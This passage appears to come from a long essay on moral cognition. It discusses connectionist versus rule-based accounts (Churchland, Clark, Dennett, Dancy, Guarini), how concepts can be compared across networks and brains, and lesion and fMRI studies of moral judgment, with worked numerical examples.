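Two cycles of lookahead give 810,000 sequences of moves, and four give about $6.6 \times 10^{11}$, which Churchland rounds up to a trillion. A computer that evaluates 100 million sequences a second would need 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, to evaluate a trillion sequences for one move. Programmers made this practical by ignoring unpromising moves and using faster machines, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Churchland puts the fastest cyclic process in a brain at about 100 cycles a second, so a brain that evaluated one sequence per cycle would take more than two hundred years to complete four cycles of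 lookahead.

So human players don't choose their moves by exhaustive search. But the huge numbers come from looking ahead, not from using rules. A child can apply the rule "don't take other people's food" without first working through a trillion possible futures. Churchland also emphasises that the brain carries out trillions of small operations at the same time, and such a brain could in principle compare a situation with thousands of stored rules at once. The arithmetic is evidence against a brain that looks up rules one at a time, but it leaves open whether the brain represents rules in some other way.

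### What Clark thinks words are for

Andy Clark agrees that a skilled person knows more than any list of maxims could convey. But in *Word and Action*, Clark (2000) objects to Churchland's inference that the rules we can state are only a "pale and partial reflection" of moral character. He compares this to calling a plough a pale reflection of a farmer's skill. A plough lets the farmer work ground she couldn't work with her hands, which it does without copying her skill.

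In 1996, Clark had already described how people use moral language to settle on a course of action together, for instance when a society decides what to allow in cases of euthanasia. Doctors, patients and religious groups state what they want and fear, usually in rough summaries, and exchange proposals until they reach something that most of them can accept. Each participant's trained sense of the matter may be richer than anything they say, but the others can respond only to what that person says and does.

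In *Word and Action*, Clark adds that words help people learn moral categories in the first place. Connectionist learning procedures are good at finding features that often occur together, but worse at finding relations between features. In poker, for example, the hands 9-10-J-Q-K and 10-J-Q-K-A contain different cards, but their similarity is obvious once someone labels both "straight". He thinks that words such as "promise", "duty" and "greedy" do the same for conduct. One person's greed may involve cake and another's inheritance tax, and without the word a child might never notice the resemblance.

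His evidence is an experiment with chimpanzees by Thompson, Oden and Boysen. They taught chimpanzees to associate one plastic token with pairs of matching objects, such as two cups, and another with pairs that differ, such as a cup and a shoe. We can write $s(x,y)=1$ when two things are alike and $s(x,y)=0$ when they are not. The trained chimpanzees could then solve a harder problem, which was to say whether two pairs showed the same relation:

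$$s\big(s(a,b),\,s(c,d)\big)$$

For two cups and two shoes, both inner values are 1, so the answer is "same". For a cup with a shoe and a ball with a banana, both inner values are 0, so the answer is also "same". For two cups beside a cup and a shoe, the values are 1 and 0, so the answer is "different". Chimpanzees without the token training could not learn the task. Clark conjectures that the trained ones pictured the token for each pair and compared the two tokens.

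This experiment supports only part of Clark's case, though Churchland offers no experimental evidence for the Aunt Betty example. It involved cups and shoes, which are very different from promises. The plastic tokens were also labels rather than rules, so the experiment suggests that symbols help a creature notice abstract relations, but it doesn't show that the creature also needs general principles.

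Clark gives a different argument for rules. Once someone has put a thought into words, they can return to it, compare it with other thoughts and criticise it. He compares this to arithmetic. According to the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, people share with other animals a rough sense of more and less, but they need number symbols to tell 52 from 53. For Clark, moral maxims similarly give people fixed points while they look at a problem from several sides.

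Bruce Hunter, one of the volume's editors, objected that words might help people discuss and judge conduct without any rule guiding what an individual does. Clark replies that people judge their own conduct too. A woman about to send an angry email may ask herself how she would feel if she received it, or whether sending it would be cowardly. The standard she uses to judge the email then helps her decide whether to send it. This seems right, and it gives rules a role in individual thought that is easy to miss in the basketball example. Players don't consult rules during a fast break, but they may well go over their mistakes with the coach afterwards.

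### What the two still disagree about

Churchland conceded a great deal in his reply, published in the volume by Campbell and Hunter. He agreed that an account of moral thought that covers only brain mechanisms "will be missing something vital", and said the same of science, where researchers depend on instruments, diagrams and printed arguments. Language lets a society build up useful doctrine over many lifetimes, discuss how to apply it, and follow consistent procedures for identifying and punishing violations. Churchland even thought Clark had underestimated how profoundly all this changes human life.

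But he insisted that rules of this kind are mostly outside the head. Clark's rules are like pencil and paper in long multiplication, where a person writes down the 6 and carries the 1 because the page holds the figures more reliably than memory does. On the traditional view, a moral person has instead internalised a set of rules that help to produce their behaviour. Churchland added that rules are useless to anyone who can't already recognise what they mention, as "Don't humiliate people" is to someone who can't see humiliation. He also thought that most social life runs smoothly without rules, which people use mainly when something has gone wrong.

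The point about recognition holds in simple cases but not in general. A child has to recognise distress before a rule about causing it can be of use. But nobody could recognise a breach of copyright or a conflict of interest before learning some of the rules that define them, so learning those rules is part of learning to recognise such cases.

In *Making Moral Space*, his answer to Churchland's reply, Clark admits that their difference is hard to pin down, but says it concerns the role of moral talk and what morality is. His earlier paper shows why the two issues are connected. For Churchland, moral skill is skill in finding one's way around the social world. Clark objects that people partly make the social world by talking about it. He compares this to finance, where traders first exchanged goods, then contracts to deliver goods later, then options on those contracts, and each new label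 created something new to trade.

His moral example is the right to refuse life-prolonging medical treatment. Some judges and lawyers had begun to call it a "right to die", a phrase that appears in *Cruzan*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1990. A right to refuse treatment gives a patient a claim to be left alone, but if courts accepted the new label, people could argue that a doctor may help the patient to die. The label changed which arguments people could make, without anyone's brain having to become better at detecting a fact that was already there.

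One can accept this and still think that moral talk has limits. Clark himself allows that human flourishing sets some limits, although he thinks there are very many ways to flourish. Moral labels also need justification. People have to argue about whether the phrase "right to die" helps them notice what a suffering patient is owed or assumes a conclusion about what doctors may do.

Churchland's 2015 paper doesn't address Clark's objection, and one of its examples illustrates the objection. Churchland returns to the abortion debate, where opponents cite rival rules, one about an innocent person's right to live and another about a woman's right to control her own body. He argues that the real dispute is over whether to classify a fetus as a person. But both sides accept that killing innocent persons is wrong, and if nobody accepted a rule like that, the classification would be much less urgent.

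### Dennett's serial machine

Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind, gives language a larger role in individual thought than Clark does. In computing, a virtual machine is a program that makes one kind of computer behave like another, as when a laptop runs games written for an old console. Dennett proposed in 1991 that the conscious human mind is a virtual machine that works roughly one step at a time, running on the brain's parallel hardware. People install much of it by learning a language, which lets them rehearse and review what they are doing and keep ideas in mind long enough to examine them. DeMoss quotes his remark that a creature without language has no talent for "wresting concepts from their connectionist nests". Such a creature might treat others fairly but couldn't ask itself whether it had done so.

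Churchland (2007), in *Neurophilosophy at Work*, rejects this account. He thinks consciousness comes from hardware that humans share with many other animals, and in particular from recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back to earlier units. In a simple recurrent network, the pattern in the hidden units at step $t$ depends on the current input and on the previous hidden pattern:

$$\mathbf{h}_t = f(U\mathbf{x}_t + W\mathbf{h}_{t-1})$$

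Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the input, $\mathbf{h}_{t-1}$ is the pattern one step earlier, and $U$ and $W$ are tables of connection weights. Such a network can produce an orderly sequence of states, so Churchland sees no need to add a serial computer.

That reply works well as an account of how thoughts come to follow one another in time, but less well for moral thought. Walking is also an orderly sequence, but a person doesn't review one step by taking the next. Dennett wanted to explain how a person can take a concept they have been using and think about the concept itself. A recurrent network might be able to learn to do that, but the equation alone doesn't show that it would, or that it could learn to without words. Dennett's claim that language installs the ability is itself a hypothesis about development. To test it, researchers would need to find out whether children begin to review their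 own conduct only as they learn to talk about it.

### Whether a moral concept must have a pattern

The philosophers discussed so far disagree about whether people use rules. Moral particularists go further and doubt that there are true general principles to use. In *A particularistic moral mind*, Marrone (2021) summarises and then criticises the position of Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist. Dancy holds that there are no general or universal moral principles, that acting morally isn't applying principles to cases, and that a moral person is not someone who has principles.

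Dancy's main reason is that the same consideration can count in different directions in different cases. If you borrowed a book from me, that is normally a reason to give it back. But if you then learn that I stole it from the library, having borrowed it from me may be no reason at all to return it to me. A principle that borrowing something is always a reason to return it to the lender would therefore be false.

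Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply that people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases with a fair amount of agreement. They argue that people could not do this if right acts had nothing in common except being called right. So there must be a pattern in the ordinary facts about those acts, such as who gets hurt and who agreed to what. A statement of that pattern, however complicated, would be a moral principle.

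Dancy answers that learners might pick up the concept as a neural network does, from examples and resemblances to earlier cases, without extracting a principle. This shows how people might avoid consulting principles, but it doesn't yet answer Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument. That argument requires only that a pattern exists, and a network that generalises successfully has picked up some pattern.

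Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, suggests a different solution. He holds that no one can fully codify morality, and that humans learn properly from moral examples because they share a "form of life". On this view, two children extend the same examples to new cases in the same way because they have similar needs, reactions and upbringings. That would explain their agreement without assuming a simple pattern in the acts themselves. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could still reply that if these shared reactions depend in a regular way on the facts of a case, there is a pattern after all, though describing it may require mentioning human reactions.

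The length of such a description matters a great deal. Suppose that each case has 30 features, each either present or absent, which gives $2^{30}$ possible cases, or just over a billion. A table of someone's verdicts on all of them would describe that person's judgments perfectly and would be a rule in a minimal sense, but no one could learn it or use it to give advice. Similarly, if a trained network always gives the same output for the same input, its equations and weights describe exactly what it does, so the claim that no rule of any kind describes it is too strong. Dancy's view is more plausible as the claim that no rule short enough for people to grasp describes good moral judgment.

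### Guarini's networks

The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion by building networks that learn to classify cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), he uses simple recurrent networks of the type above to question whether neural networks support particularism. A recurrent network can take in a description one part at a time, so "Jack kills Jill" and "Jill kills Jack" leave it in different states even though the parts are the same.

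Guarini distinguishes rules that settle a verdict, such as "Killing is always wrong," from contributory standards, such as "Killing counts against an act." Under a contributory standard, a feature counts for or against an act, but other features can outweigh it. He also asks whether a standard is surveyable, meaning short and simple enough for a person to take in.

An invented example shows how a network could follow contributory standards without containing any sentences. Let $k$, $d$, $s$ and $r$ be 1 when a case involves killing, letting die, self-defence or revenge, and 0 otherwise. One unit adds them up with learned weights:

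$$S = -2k - d + 3s - 2r$$

The unit classifies an act as acceptable if $S$ is above zero. Killing in self-defence scores 1 and passes, while killing in revenge scores −4 and letting someone die out of revenge scores −3. The unit has no list of rules to look through, yet four short standards, one for each weight, describe its behaviour exactly. Whether it represents those standards depends on what we mean by "represents". The weight of −2 on killing lowers an act's score, as the standard describes, but the network can't do anything else with that standard, such as question it or explain it to somebody.

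Dancy could object that this unit is too simple, since each feature always counts in the same direction. A network with hidden units can handle features that change direction. For example, its score might include the terms $p - 2pc$, where $p$ stands for someone's pleasure and $c$ for cruelty. Pleasure then adds 1 in ordinary cases and subtracts 1 when it comes from cruelty. But we can state this exception in a few words, so a change of direction doesn't by itself show that principles can't cover a case. To show that, Dancy needs exceptions that continue indefinitely, with no manageable order.

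Guarini analysed the hidden units of his trained networks and found contributory standards a useful way to interpret them. His results count against inferring that a system has no principles just because it is a neural network. They don't show that human moral judgment has a surveyable structure, because he chose the features and supplied the verdicts. It is not surprising that networks trained on cases described by a few clear features seem to follow a few clear standards. In real situations, people have to pick out the morally relevant features themselves, and Churchland thinks this skill matters most.

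Networks like these do better at classifying cases than at reconsidering them. Suppose a woman thinks it acceptable to let one patient die to treat five others, but unacceptable to kill one for the same purpose. She can test her view with a pair of cases that differ only in whether someone kills or lets die. If the difference still seems to matter, she has grounds for saying that killing is worse than letting die. If it doesn't, she may change one of her verdicts. Guarini considered this method of contrast cases alongside his simulations and concluded that particularists may underestimate the role of some principles. Someone can change a network's verdict by training it on new labels, but the network has not reached the new verdict by reasoning about the cases.

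In *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, Guarini (2013) describes the space his network learns as structured by implicit reasons, but says that the network on its own can't represent reasons explicitly or offer them to itself or anyone else. Some higher-level process could use the similarities the network has learned to reason from one case to another. This fits well with Clark's view that people combine trained recognition with words, though Guarini's networks don't show whether the higher-level process has to use language.

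Explicit reasoning would not make all of a person's moral views consistent either. Guarini thinks that comparing similar cases can help make a few judgments cohere, but that the computation becomes unmanageable for a person's whole moral outlook. With just 50 judgments, each of which a person might keep or give up, there are $2^{50}$ combinations, or about a quadrillion. So defenders of rules also have a problem with time. In practice, people tend to check a principle only against the cases they happen to think of.

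## Whether a brain and a machine can share a moral concept

Guarini chose the features his networks received, so he knew what their inputs stood for. Nobody has drawn up a list of features that a human brain and a machine both use. On Churchland's account, a concept is a place in one network's activation space. A network with two hidden units might have its prototype of lying at (0.9, 0.2), but a network with eighty hidden units has no such position. In another network with two hidden units, the same pair of numbers might stand for kindness, because its training started from different random weights. Taken literally, the account implies that no two networks share a concept, and that no two people do either, since no two brains have the same cells and wiring.

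Moral agreement is hard to define when a person and a machine may not share the same concepts. Suppose a nurse and a computer program both classify a doctor's remark as a lie. If the program's category covers every false statement, including honest mistakes, the two have given the same verdict but agree only that the remark was false. Disagreement also depends on shared concepts. Two people who differ over whether a white lie is wrong must both be thinking about lying, or they are talking about different things.

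### Fodor and Lepore's objection

Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, two philosophers of mind and language, turned this problem into an objection to Churchland in 1992. Churchland claimed that two concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same space. Fodor and Lepore objected that we can use this test on two minds only if we know that their spaces have the same dimensions, which in a theory of meaning requires the dimensions to mean the same thing. For example, if you and I both place acts on a scale of harm and a scale of deceit, we can compare our concepts of lying only if we mean the same by "harm" and "deceit". The test therefore relies on sameness of meaning, which was the problem the theory was supposed to avoid.

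Fodor and Lepore add in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) that the geometry does not determine which dimensions to choose. We could locate apples in a space of colours, because typical apples are red, or locate red in a space of fruits, because a typical red is the red of apples.

We also need to know what gives a dimension its meaning. If lying gets its meaning from its position on the scale of deceit, then deceit must get its meaning from somewhere else, and placing it in a further space only postpones the question. Churchland could say that deceit gets its meaning from its causal connections with actual deceptions. Fodor and Lepore reply that lying could then get its meaning from its causal connections with actual lies, without needing a position in the space.

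Finally, people have different beliefs. One person might place Nebraska on a scale of nearness to Guadalajara, while another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has an extra dimension, and we can't tell from the geometry how much this matters. In the same way, a religious believer might rank lies partly by how much they offend God, while an atheist has no such scale.

Fodor and Lepore deny that rough similarity of meaning is enough for sharing a concept, because we explain what people do by connecting their desires and beliefs. If someone wants a diamond and believes that only one shop sells diamonds, we expect them to go there. If they know the shop sells only imitations, we don't, however similar the stones are. Appearing to keep a promise can also be very similar to keeping it, but someone who wants to keep a promise won't be satisfied with only appearing to.

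In *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, Shea (2003) agrees that similarity of meaning would make no sense if sameness of meaning were impossible. But he points out that Churchland's theory allows for sameness as a limiting case, such as two networks with exactly the same design, starting weights and training. The theory is therefore coherent, but the diamond example still shows that close similarity can explain someone's action only if it is in the respect they care about.

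### Comparing distances instead of positions

Churchland replied in 1998 that a point's position relative to the axes doesn't matter. In a passage that Shea quotes, he says a point gets its content partly from its position relative to the other meaningful points in the space, and partly from its causal relations to stable features of the environment. Similarly, two maps of a country can differ in scale and orientation, but we can tell that they show the same towns from the pattern of distances between the towns.

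Churchland relied on a method from Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*. The method starts by giving the same $m$ examples to two networks and recording the pattern of activity that each example produces in their hidden units. For each network separately, the experimenter then works out the distance between every pair of patterns, which gives a list of $m(m-1)/2$ distances. The similarity of the two networks is the correlation between their lists:

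$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the distances for pair $i$ in networks A and B, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are their averages. A perfect match gives 1, and unrelated lists give about 0. The networks can have different numbers of units because the method never matches individual units across networks.

An invented example uses three kinds of act:

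| Pair | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Lying and cheating | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Lying and helping | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Cheating and helping | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The average distance is 0.7 in A and 1.0 in B. Subtracting the averages leaves −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, and −0.7, 0.4 and 0.3 for B. The numerator is 0.35 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.53. The denominator is $\sqrt{0.38 \times 0.74}$, which is only slightly larger, so the correlation is about 0.999. Lying is close to cheating and far from helping in both networks, even though network A might have three hidden units and network B fifty.

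Shea says that Laakso and Cottrell, in their longer 2000 paper, compared the rank order of the distances, from the closest pair to the most distant, instead of the distances themselves. The three pairs have the same order in A and B, so A and B would match perfectly on that measure.

### The colour experiments

Laakso and Cottrell tested their method by training networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different senses, they described the samples to the networks in four ways. Three used measurements of the light at twelve wavelengths, written as decimals, as binary digits, or as bumps of activity spread over groups of five units. The fourth used only the sample's serial number, which gave some information about colour because the samples were numbered in order, beginning with the reds.

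The first experiment used five networks for each kind of description, all with three hidden units. Networks trained on the same kind of description had correlations above 0.87, although they started from different random weights. Across the three descriptions based on light, the correlations were above 0.8. Networks trained on serial numbers matched the others somewhat less well.

The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. The rest had an average correlation of 0.934 with other networks that received the same kind of description. Their hidden patterns correlated only weakly with the inputs, at about 0.23 for the light measurements and 0.33 for the serial numbers, so they hadn't just copied the structure of the inputs.

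These results are good evidence that networks of different sizes can arrive at the same structure, but weaker evidence that networks with different senses can. The three descriptions based on light were already quite similar before any training, with correlations of about 0.6 to nearly 1. Only the serial numbers were very different, and in the second experiment the networks that used them had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those that used light. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was probably the reason. That may be right, but a child who learns about lying from people's faces and a program that learns about it from text are more like a light network and a serial-number network than like two light networks.

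All the networks also learned from the same samples with the same five labels. People from different societies learn about conduct from different examples, and often from different verdicts on the same example. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that the simulations therefore can't resolve Fodor and Lepore's worry about people with unrelated histories. Even the same training may not produce the same arrangement of examples. Shea cites work by Dawson and colleagues in which networks learned the same task but arranged their examples quite differently.

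### Same structure, different subject or conduct

A high correlation can also hide a large difference. Suppose network C has distances of 0.6, 1.0 and 0.9 for the three pairs in the table. C puts lying more than half as far from cheating as from helping, whereas A puts lying close to cheating. Yet the correlation between A and C is about 0.99, and both rank the pairs in the same order. Three distances are far too few for a serious test (the 627 colour samples gave 196,251), but the problem remains with more examples, because a correlation ignores how large the distances are on average.

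Two systems can also match perfectly and be about different things. A network that sorts paints might put scarlet 0.2 from crimson and 1.0 from green, with crimson 0.9 from green. These are A's distances for lying, cheating and helping, but none of the paint network's points are about lying. Laakso and Cottrell's method would never match scarlet with lying, because the experimenter pairs the points that come from the same example. The causal connection with the example therefore determines what each point is about, and Fodor and Lepore can ask again why the distances are needed.

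They also accuse Churchland of confusing two kinds of space. The dimensions of a neural space are cells or units, while those of a semantic space are features that a person takes things to have. Matching brain states across brains of different sizes doesn't by itself match meanings. Suppose that our concepts of a rock agree about hardness, colour and weight, but you also think that rocks are more alive than turtles. My three dimensions fit inside your larger space, but it would be odd to say that we have the same concept.

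Shea replies that this objection still assumes that each hidden unit has its own meaning. He thinks that meaning belongs to clusters, the groups of nearby points that form during training, and networks of different sizes can form the same clusters. On his theory, the distances between points show which clusters a network has. A cluster's meaning depends on the property that its examples share and that helps explain how the network gets its answers right. A close match between two networks trained on the same examples is then good evidence that they share concepts, but they could also share concepts without matching closely.

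This seems to be the best answer to Fodor and Lepore, though it gives up the idea that a concept's meaning consists even partly in its position among other concepts. It also gives a sensible result in moral cases. The believer and the atheist both have a concept of lying if each has a cluster that picks out lies, and their disagreement about God is then a disagreement about the same acts. A machine could share the concept by having such a cluster too. In the rocks case, Shea would say that we are both thinking about rocks and that you have very strange beliefs about them.

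Sharing a concept in this sense doesn't guarantee similar conduct. For example, two networks might each have a single hidden unit. In the first, lying produces an activation of 0.1, cheating 0.2 and helping 0.9. In the second, the values are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The distances between the acts are the same in both networks, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is 1. Each hidden unit drives an output that makes the system perform the act, using the S-shaped function from earlier with a weight of 4 and a constant of −2. The first network's output is about 0.83 for helping and 0.17 for lying, so it tends to help. The second network's outputs are the other way round, so it tends to lie.

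Shea also notices that the same distance can matter more in one part of a space than in another. If a later unit has a weight of 10 and a constant of −5, raising a hidden activation from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the output from 0.38 to 0.62, which could easily reverse a decision. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.95 changes the output by less than 0.02. He suggests measuring distances by how much difference they make to the next layer. That would solve this problem but not the problem of the mirror-image networks, where each distance makes the same amount of difference in the opposite direction.

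### Comparing human brains with models

The same idea is now standard in neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, wanted to test computer models against recordings of brain activity, but no one knew which unit in a model corresponded to which cell or patch of brain tissue. Their technique avoids that question by comparing how responses differ from one another within each system. A researcher might show someone in a scanner a set of pictures, measure how much the brain's response to each picture differs from its response to every other, and compare the resulting table with one from a network given the same pictures.

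Researchers disagree about how much a match between two such tables shows. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues say that comparisons between primate visual systems and deep neural networks have produced contradictory findings, and that mistaken inferences about mechanism could explain the contradictions. A similar mistake could arise with moral material. If the cruel acts in a set of stories are also described in the angriest words, a program that responds only to angry words could produce much the same table as a person thinking about cruelty.

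Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing pairs of distances can't capture the overall shape of a space, so they use tools from topology instead. *Mind over metrics*, a commentary in The Transmitter, says there are too many competing measures and that researchers still don't know what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

There seem to be no good studies from 2025 or 2026 that use these methods to compare language models with people on moral material, whether through brain recordings or through people's ratings of how similar two acts are. Such a study would be practical. Forty short descriptions of acts would give 780 pairs for people to rate, and researchers could compare those ratings with how similar a model's activations are for each pair. They would need to write each act in several ways, so that a cruel act was sometimes described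 in mild language and a kind one in harsh language. They would also need to measure how well people's ratings match one another. A correlation of 0.5 between a model and a person would look poor if two people typically reached 0.9, but if two people also reached only 0.5, the model would match a person about as well as another person does.

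## What brain damage and brain imaging show about moral judgment

If moral skills lie in the connections between neurons, as Churchland thinks, then damage to particular parts of the brain should impair particular skills. He offered two patients of the neurologists Antonio and Hanna Damasio as examples. One, known as Boswell, had an infection that destroyed tissue in both temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain. Afterwards he could remember only about the last forty seconds. He no longer recognised film stars and presidents, and he failed to notice negative emotions in people's faces. His eyesight was normal, but he made up innocent explanations for pictures of violent or threatening scenes.

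The other patient, EVR, was a respected accountant and a faithful husband. When he was in his mid-forties, surgeons removing a tumour damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that links decisions with emotion. His IQ was still 140, but within six months he had lost his job through irresponsibility and made a series of ruinous financial decisions. His wife divorced him, and a second marriage soon failed.

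The two cases fit Churchland's idea that moral perception and moral conduct depend on separate but connected layers. Boswell failed to see what was wrong in a scene, whereas EVR seemed to understand social life and still behaved badly. Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested EVR's social and moral reasoning in 1991 and found it normal or better. Boswell's problem may not be specifically moral, though, because anyone who can't tell that a face shows terror will have trouble telling that a scene is threatening.

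Damasio explained EVR's decline with the somatic marker hypothesis. Suppose a man is considering lending his savings to a stranger who seems trustworthy. If similar deals have hurt him before, thinking about this one brings back some of the bodily reaction he had then, such as a tight stomach, or at least the brain's record of it. The bad feeling marks the option, and he rejects it before working through all the consequences. On this hypothesis, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex links kinds of situation to bodily reactions. Without those links, EVR could describe his options and their likely results, but no option felt worse than another.

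In 1994, Antoine Bechara and colleagues tested patients like EVR with a card game in which players draw from four decks. In two decks, every card wins \$100, but penalties average \$1,250 per ten cards, for a net loss of \$250. In the other two, every card wins only \$50, but penalties average \$250 per ten cards, for a net gain of \$250. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks, while patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to the worse ones. In later experiments, healthy players sweated slightly before a risky choice, but patients with this damage did not.

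The game is good evidence that ventromedial damage harms decisions, but weaker evidence that a missing bodily signal is the reason. In 2004 Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players more closely and found that the players usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so they may not have needed a bodily signal. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah pointed out that the bad decks begin with a run of wins. When they reordered the cards so that losses came early, patients played about as well as healthy people, so the patients may instead have trouble unlearning a first impression.

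EVR had some forty years to learn about right and wrong before his operation. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues reported on two adults who had not had that chance, because the same part of their brains had been damaged before they were 16 months old. One was run over by a vehicle, and the other had surgery for a tumour. Both grew up in stable homes, with siblings who turned out well, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a 2013 review, likewise links early damage of this kind to severe antisocial behaviour that repeated attempts failed to correct.

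We would expect this difference from EVR if people need this region to learn moral concepts but can keep the concepts after losing it. That would fit Churchland's account of moral learning well. But the evidence comes largely from two people, and a child who misbehaves from infancy also has an unusual upbringing, because parents and teachers respond to the misbehaviour.

### Greene's scans and the dual-process theory

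In 2001, Joshua Greene and colleagues studied the role of emotion in healthy people's moral judgments. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve cell activity. Participants judged dilemmas based on two well-known cases. In the switch case, you can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five workers onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing a large man into the trolley's path. Acting kills one person and saves five in both cases, but more people approve of pulling the lever than of pushing the man.

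Greene's team called dilemmas like the footbridge "personal" and dilemmas like the switch "impersonal". *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) is a critical review of the results. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that researchers then associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in areas associated with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind. People were also slow to approve of the harm in personal dilemmas.

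Greene developed these findings into the dual-process theory of moral judgment, in which a fast emotional process reacts against pushing the man, while a slower, controlled process adds up the lives and favours pushing. When the two conflict, approving takes time because the person has to overcome the emotional reaction. Greene calls approval of pushing utilitarian, because utilitarians judge acts by their effects on everyone's welfare, and refusal deontological, after theories on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results.

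Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the reaction times in 2009 and found that a small set of dilemmas produced the effect. In these, fewer than 5% of participants approved of the harm. An invented example shows how that can mislead. Suppose 20 people judge an easy dilemma, and all of them refuse after 3 seconds. They then judge a hard one, where 10 approve and 10 refuse, all after 7 seconds. The average time to approve is 7 seconds, and the average time to refuse is

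$$\frac{20\times 3 + 10\times 7}{30} \approx 4.3 \text{ seconds}.$$

Approving looks much slower than refusing, though approvals took no longer than refusals in either dilemma. When McGuire's team removed the dilemmas in which almost nobody approved of the proposed action, the pattern Greene had predicted disappeared.

Greene largely accepted this and turned to other evidence. His team had asked people to judge difficult personal dilemmas while spotting the digit 5 in a moving stream. The extra task slowed approvals but not refusals, as the theory predicts. It did not make approvals rarer, though, and a later experiment with over 1,400 participants found that neither a second task nor time pressure changed how often people approved. In another experiment, participants gave an immediate answer and then a considered one. Both answers were utilitarian in about 74% of the pairs, and only about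 11% changed from deontological to utilitarian. So roughly 87% of the final utilitarian answers had also been utilitarian at first, which is hard to explain if such answers usually come from slow reasoning overruling a fast emotion.

The brain scans have a different problem. To conclude from activity in an area that a person was feeling an emotion is a reverse inference, which runs backwards from the brain to the mind. Its strength depends on what else activates the area. If $E$ means that a task involves emotion and $A$ that the area is active, then

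$$P(E\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid E)\,P(E)}{P(A\mid E)\,P(E)+P(A\mid \text{not }E)\,P(\text{not }E)}$$

Suppose half of all tasks involve emotion, and a brain area is active in 80% of those tasks. If it is active in only 10% of the others, seeing it active raises the probability that a task involves emotion from 50% to about 89%. If it is active in 60% of the others, the probability rises only to about 57%.

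The areas in Greene's theory seem closer to the second case. Several of his "emotional" areas belong to the default mode network, which is active when people's minds wander. According to Quinlan and Cohen, newer evidence links activity in this network to how much detail people hold in mind, not to the emotional tone of the experience. The philosopher Colin Klein concluded that the scans were an "extremely weak test" of the theory.

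In 2004 Greene's team also compared brain activity when people approved of a harm with activity when they rejected it. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the upper side of the frontal lobes that is active in many tasks requiring control, was more active when people approved, but so was an area associated with emotion. The team replied that the activity in the emotional area counted only against an overly simple version of their view. Quinlan and Cohen object that if the theory can fit almost any pattern of activity, no scan can refute it. This is a fair criticism of how researchers have used the scans, though the reaction times show that parts of the theory can fail a test.

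### Dilemmas after ventromedial damage

A scan can show that an area is active during moral judgment, but the activity might follow the judgment instead of producing it. Someone could decide that pushing the man is wrong and only then feel upset. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) tested this with six patients whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex had been damaged on both sides in adulthood. All six showed little empathy, embarrassment or guilt in daily life, and their skin responded abnormally weakly to upsetting pictures. The researchers compared them with twelve people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve who were healthy.

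Everyone read 50 short scenarios: 18 that raised no moral question, 11 impersonal dilemmas and 21 personal ones. The groups gave similar answers to the first two kinds. In 8 of the personal scenarios, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the work of caring for it, nearly everyone refused, including all six patients. The groups differed on the other 13, where people disagreed about what to do, such as whether to smother a baby to save a number of people. In these scenarios, the patients' odds of approving were 4.70 times those of healthy people.

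An odds ratio compares the chance of one answer with the chance of the other:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}$$

If healthy people approved 20% of the time, their odds of approving would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.70 gives odds of 1.175 for the patients, who would therefore approve 54% of the time. That difference is large, but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few patients, and the comparison with healthy people only just reached statistical significance.

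All the patients rejected the proposed act in 8 scenarios, which ten independent raters had scored as just as upsetting as the other 13. If people needed a normal emotional reaction to see anything as wrong, the patients should have approved of abandoning the baby too. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on norms they could still state, such as norms against harming people and in favour of saving more lives. Both norms count against abandoning a baby for convenience, but they conflict when smothering a baby would save several people. An emotional reaction usually helps to settle such conflicts.

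The test questions took the form "Would you … in order to …?", so they asked participants what they would do, not directly what would be right. Tassy and colleagues linked psychopathic traits to different choices but not to different judgments, so Koenigs's patients may likewise have been more willing to say they would smother the baby without being more willing to call it right.

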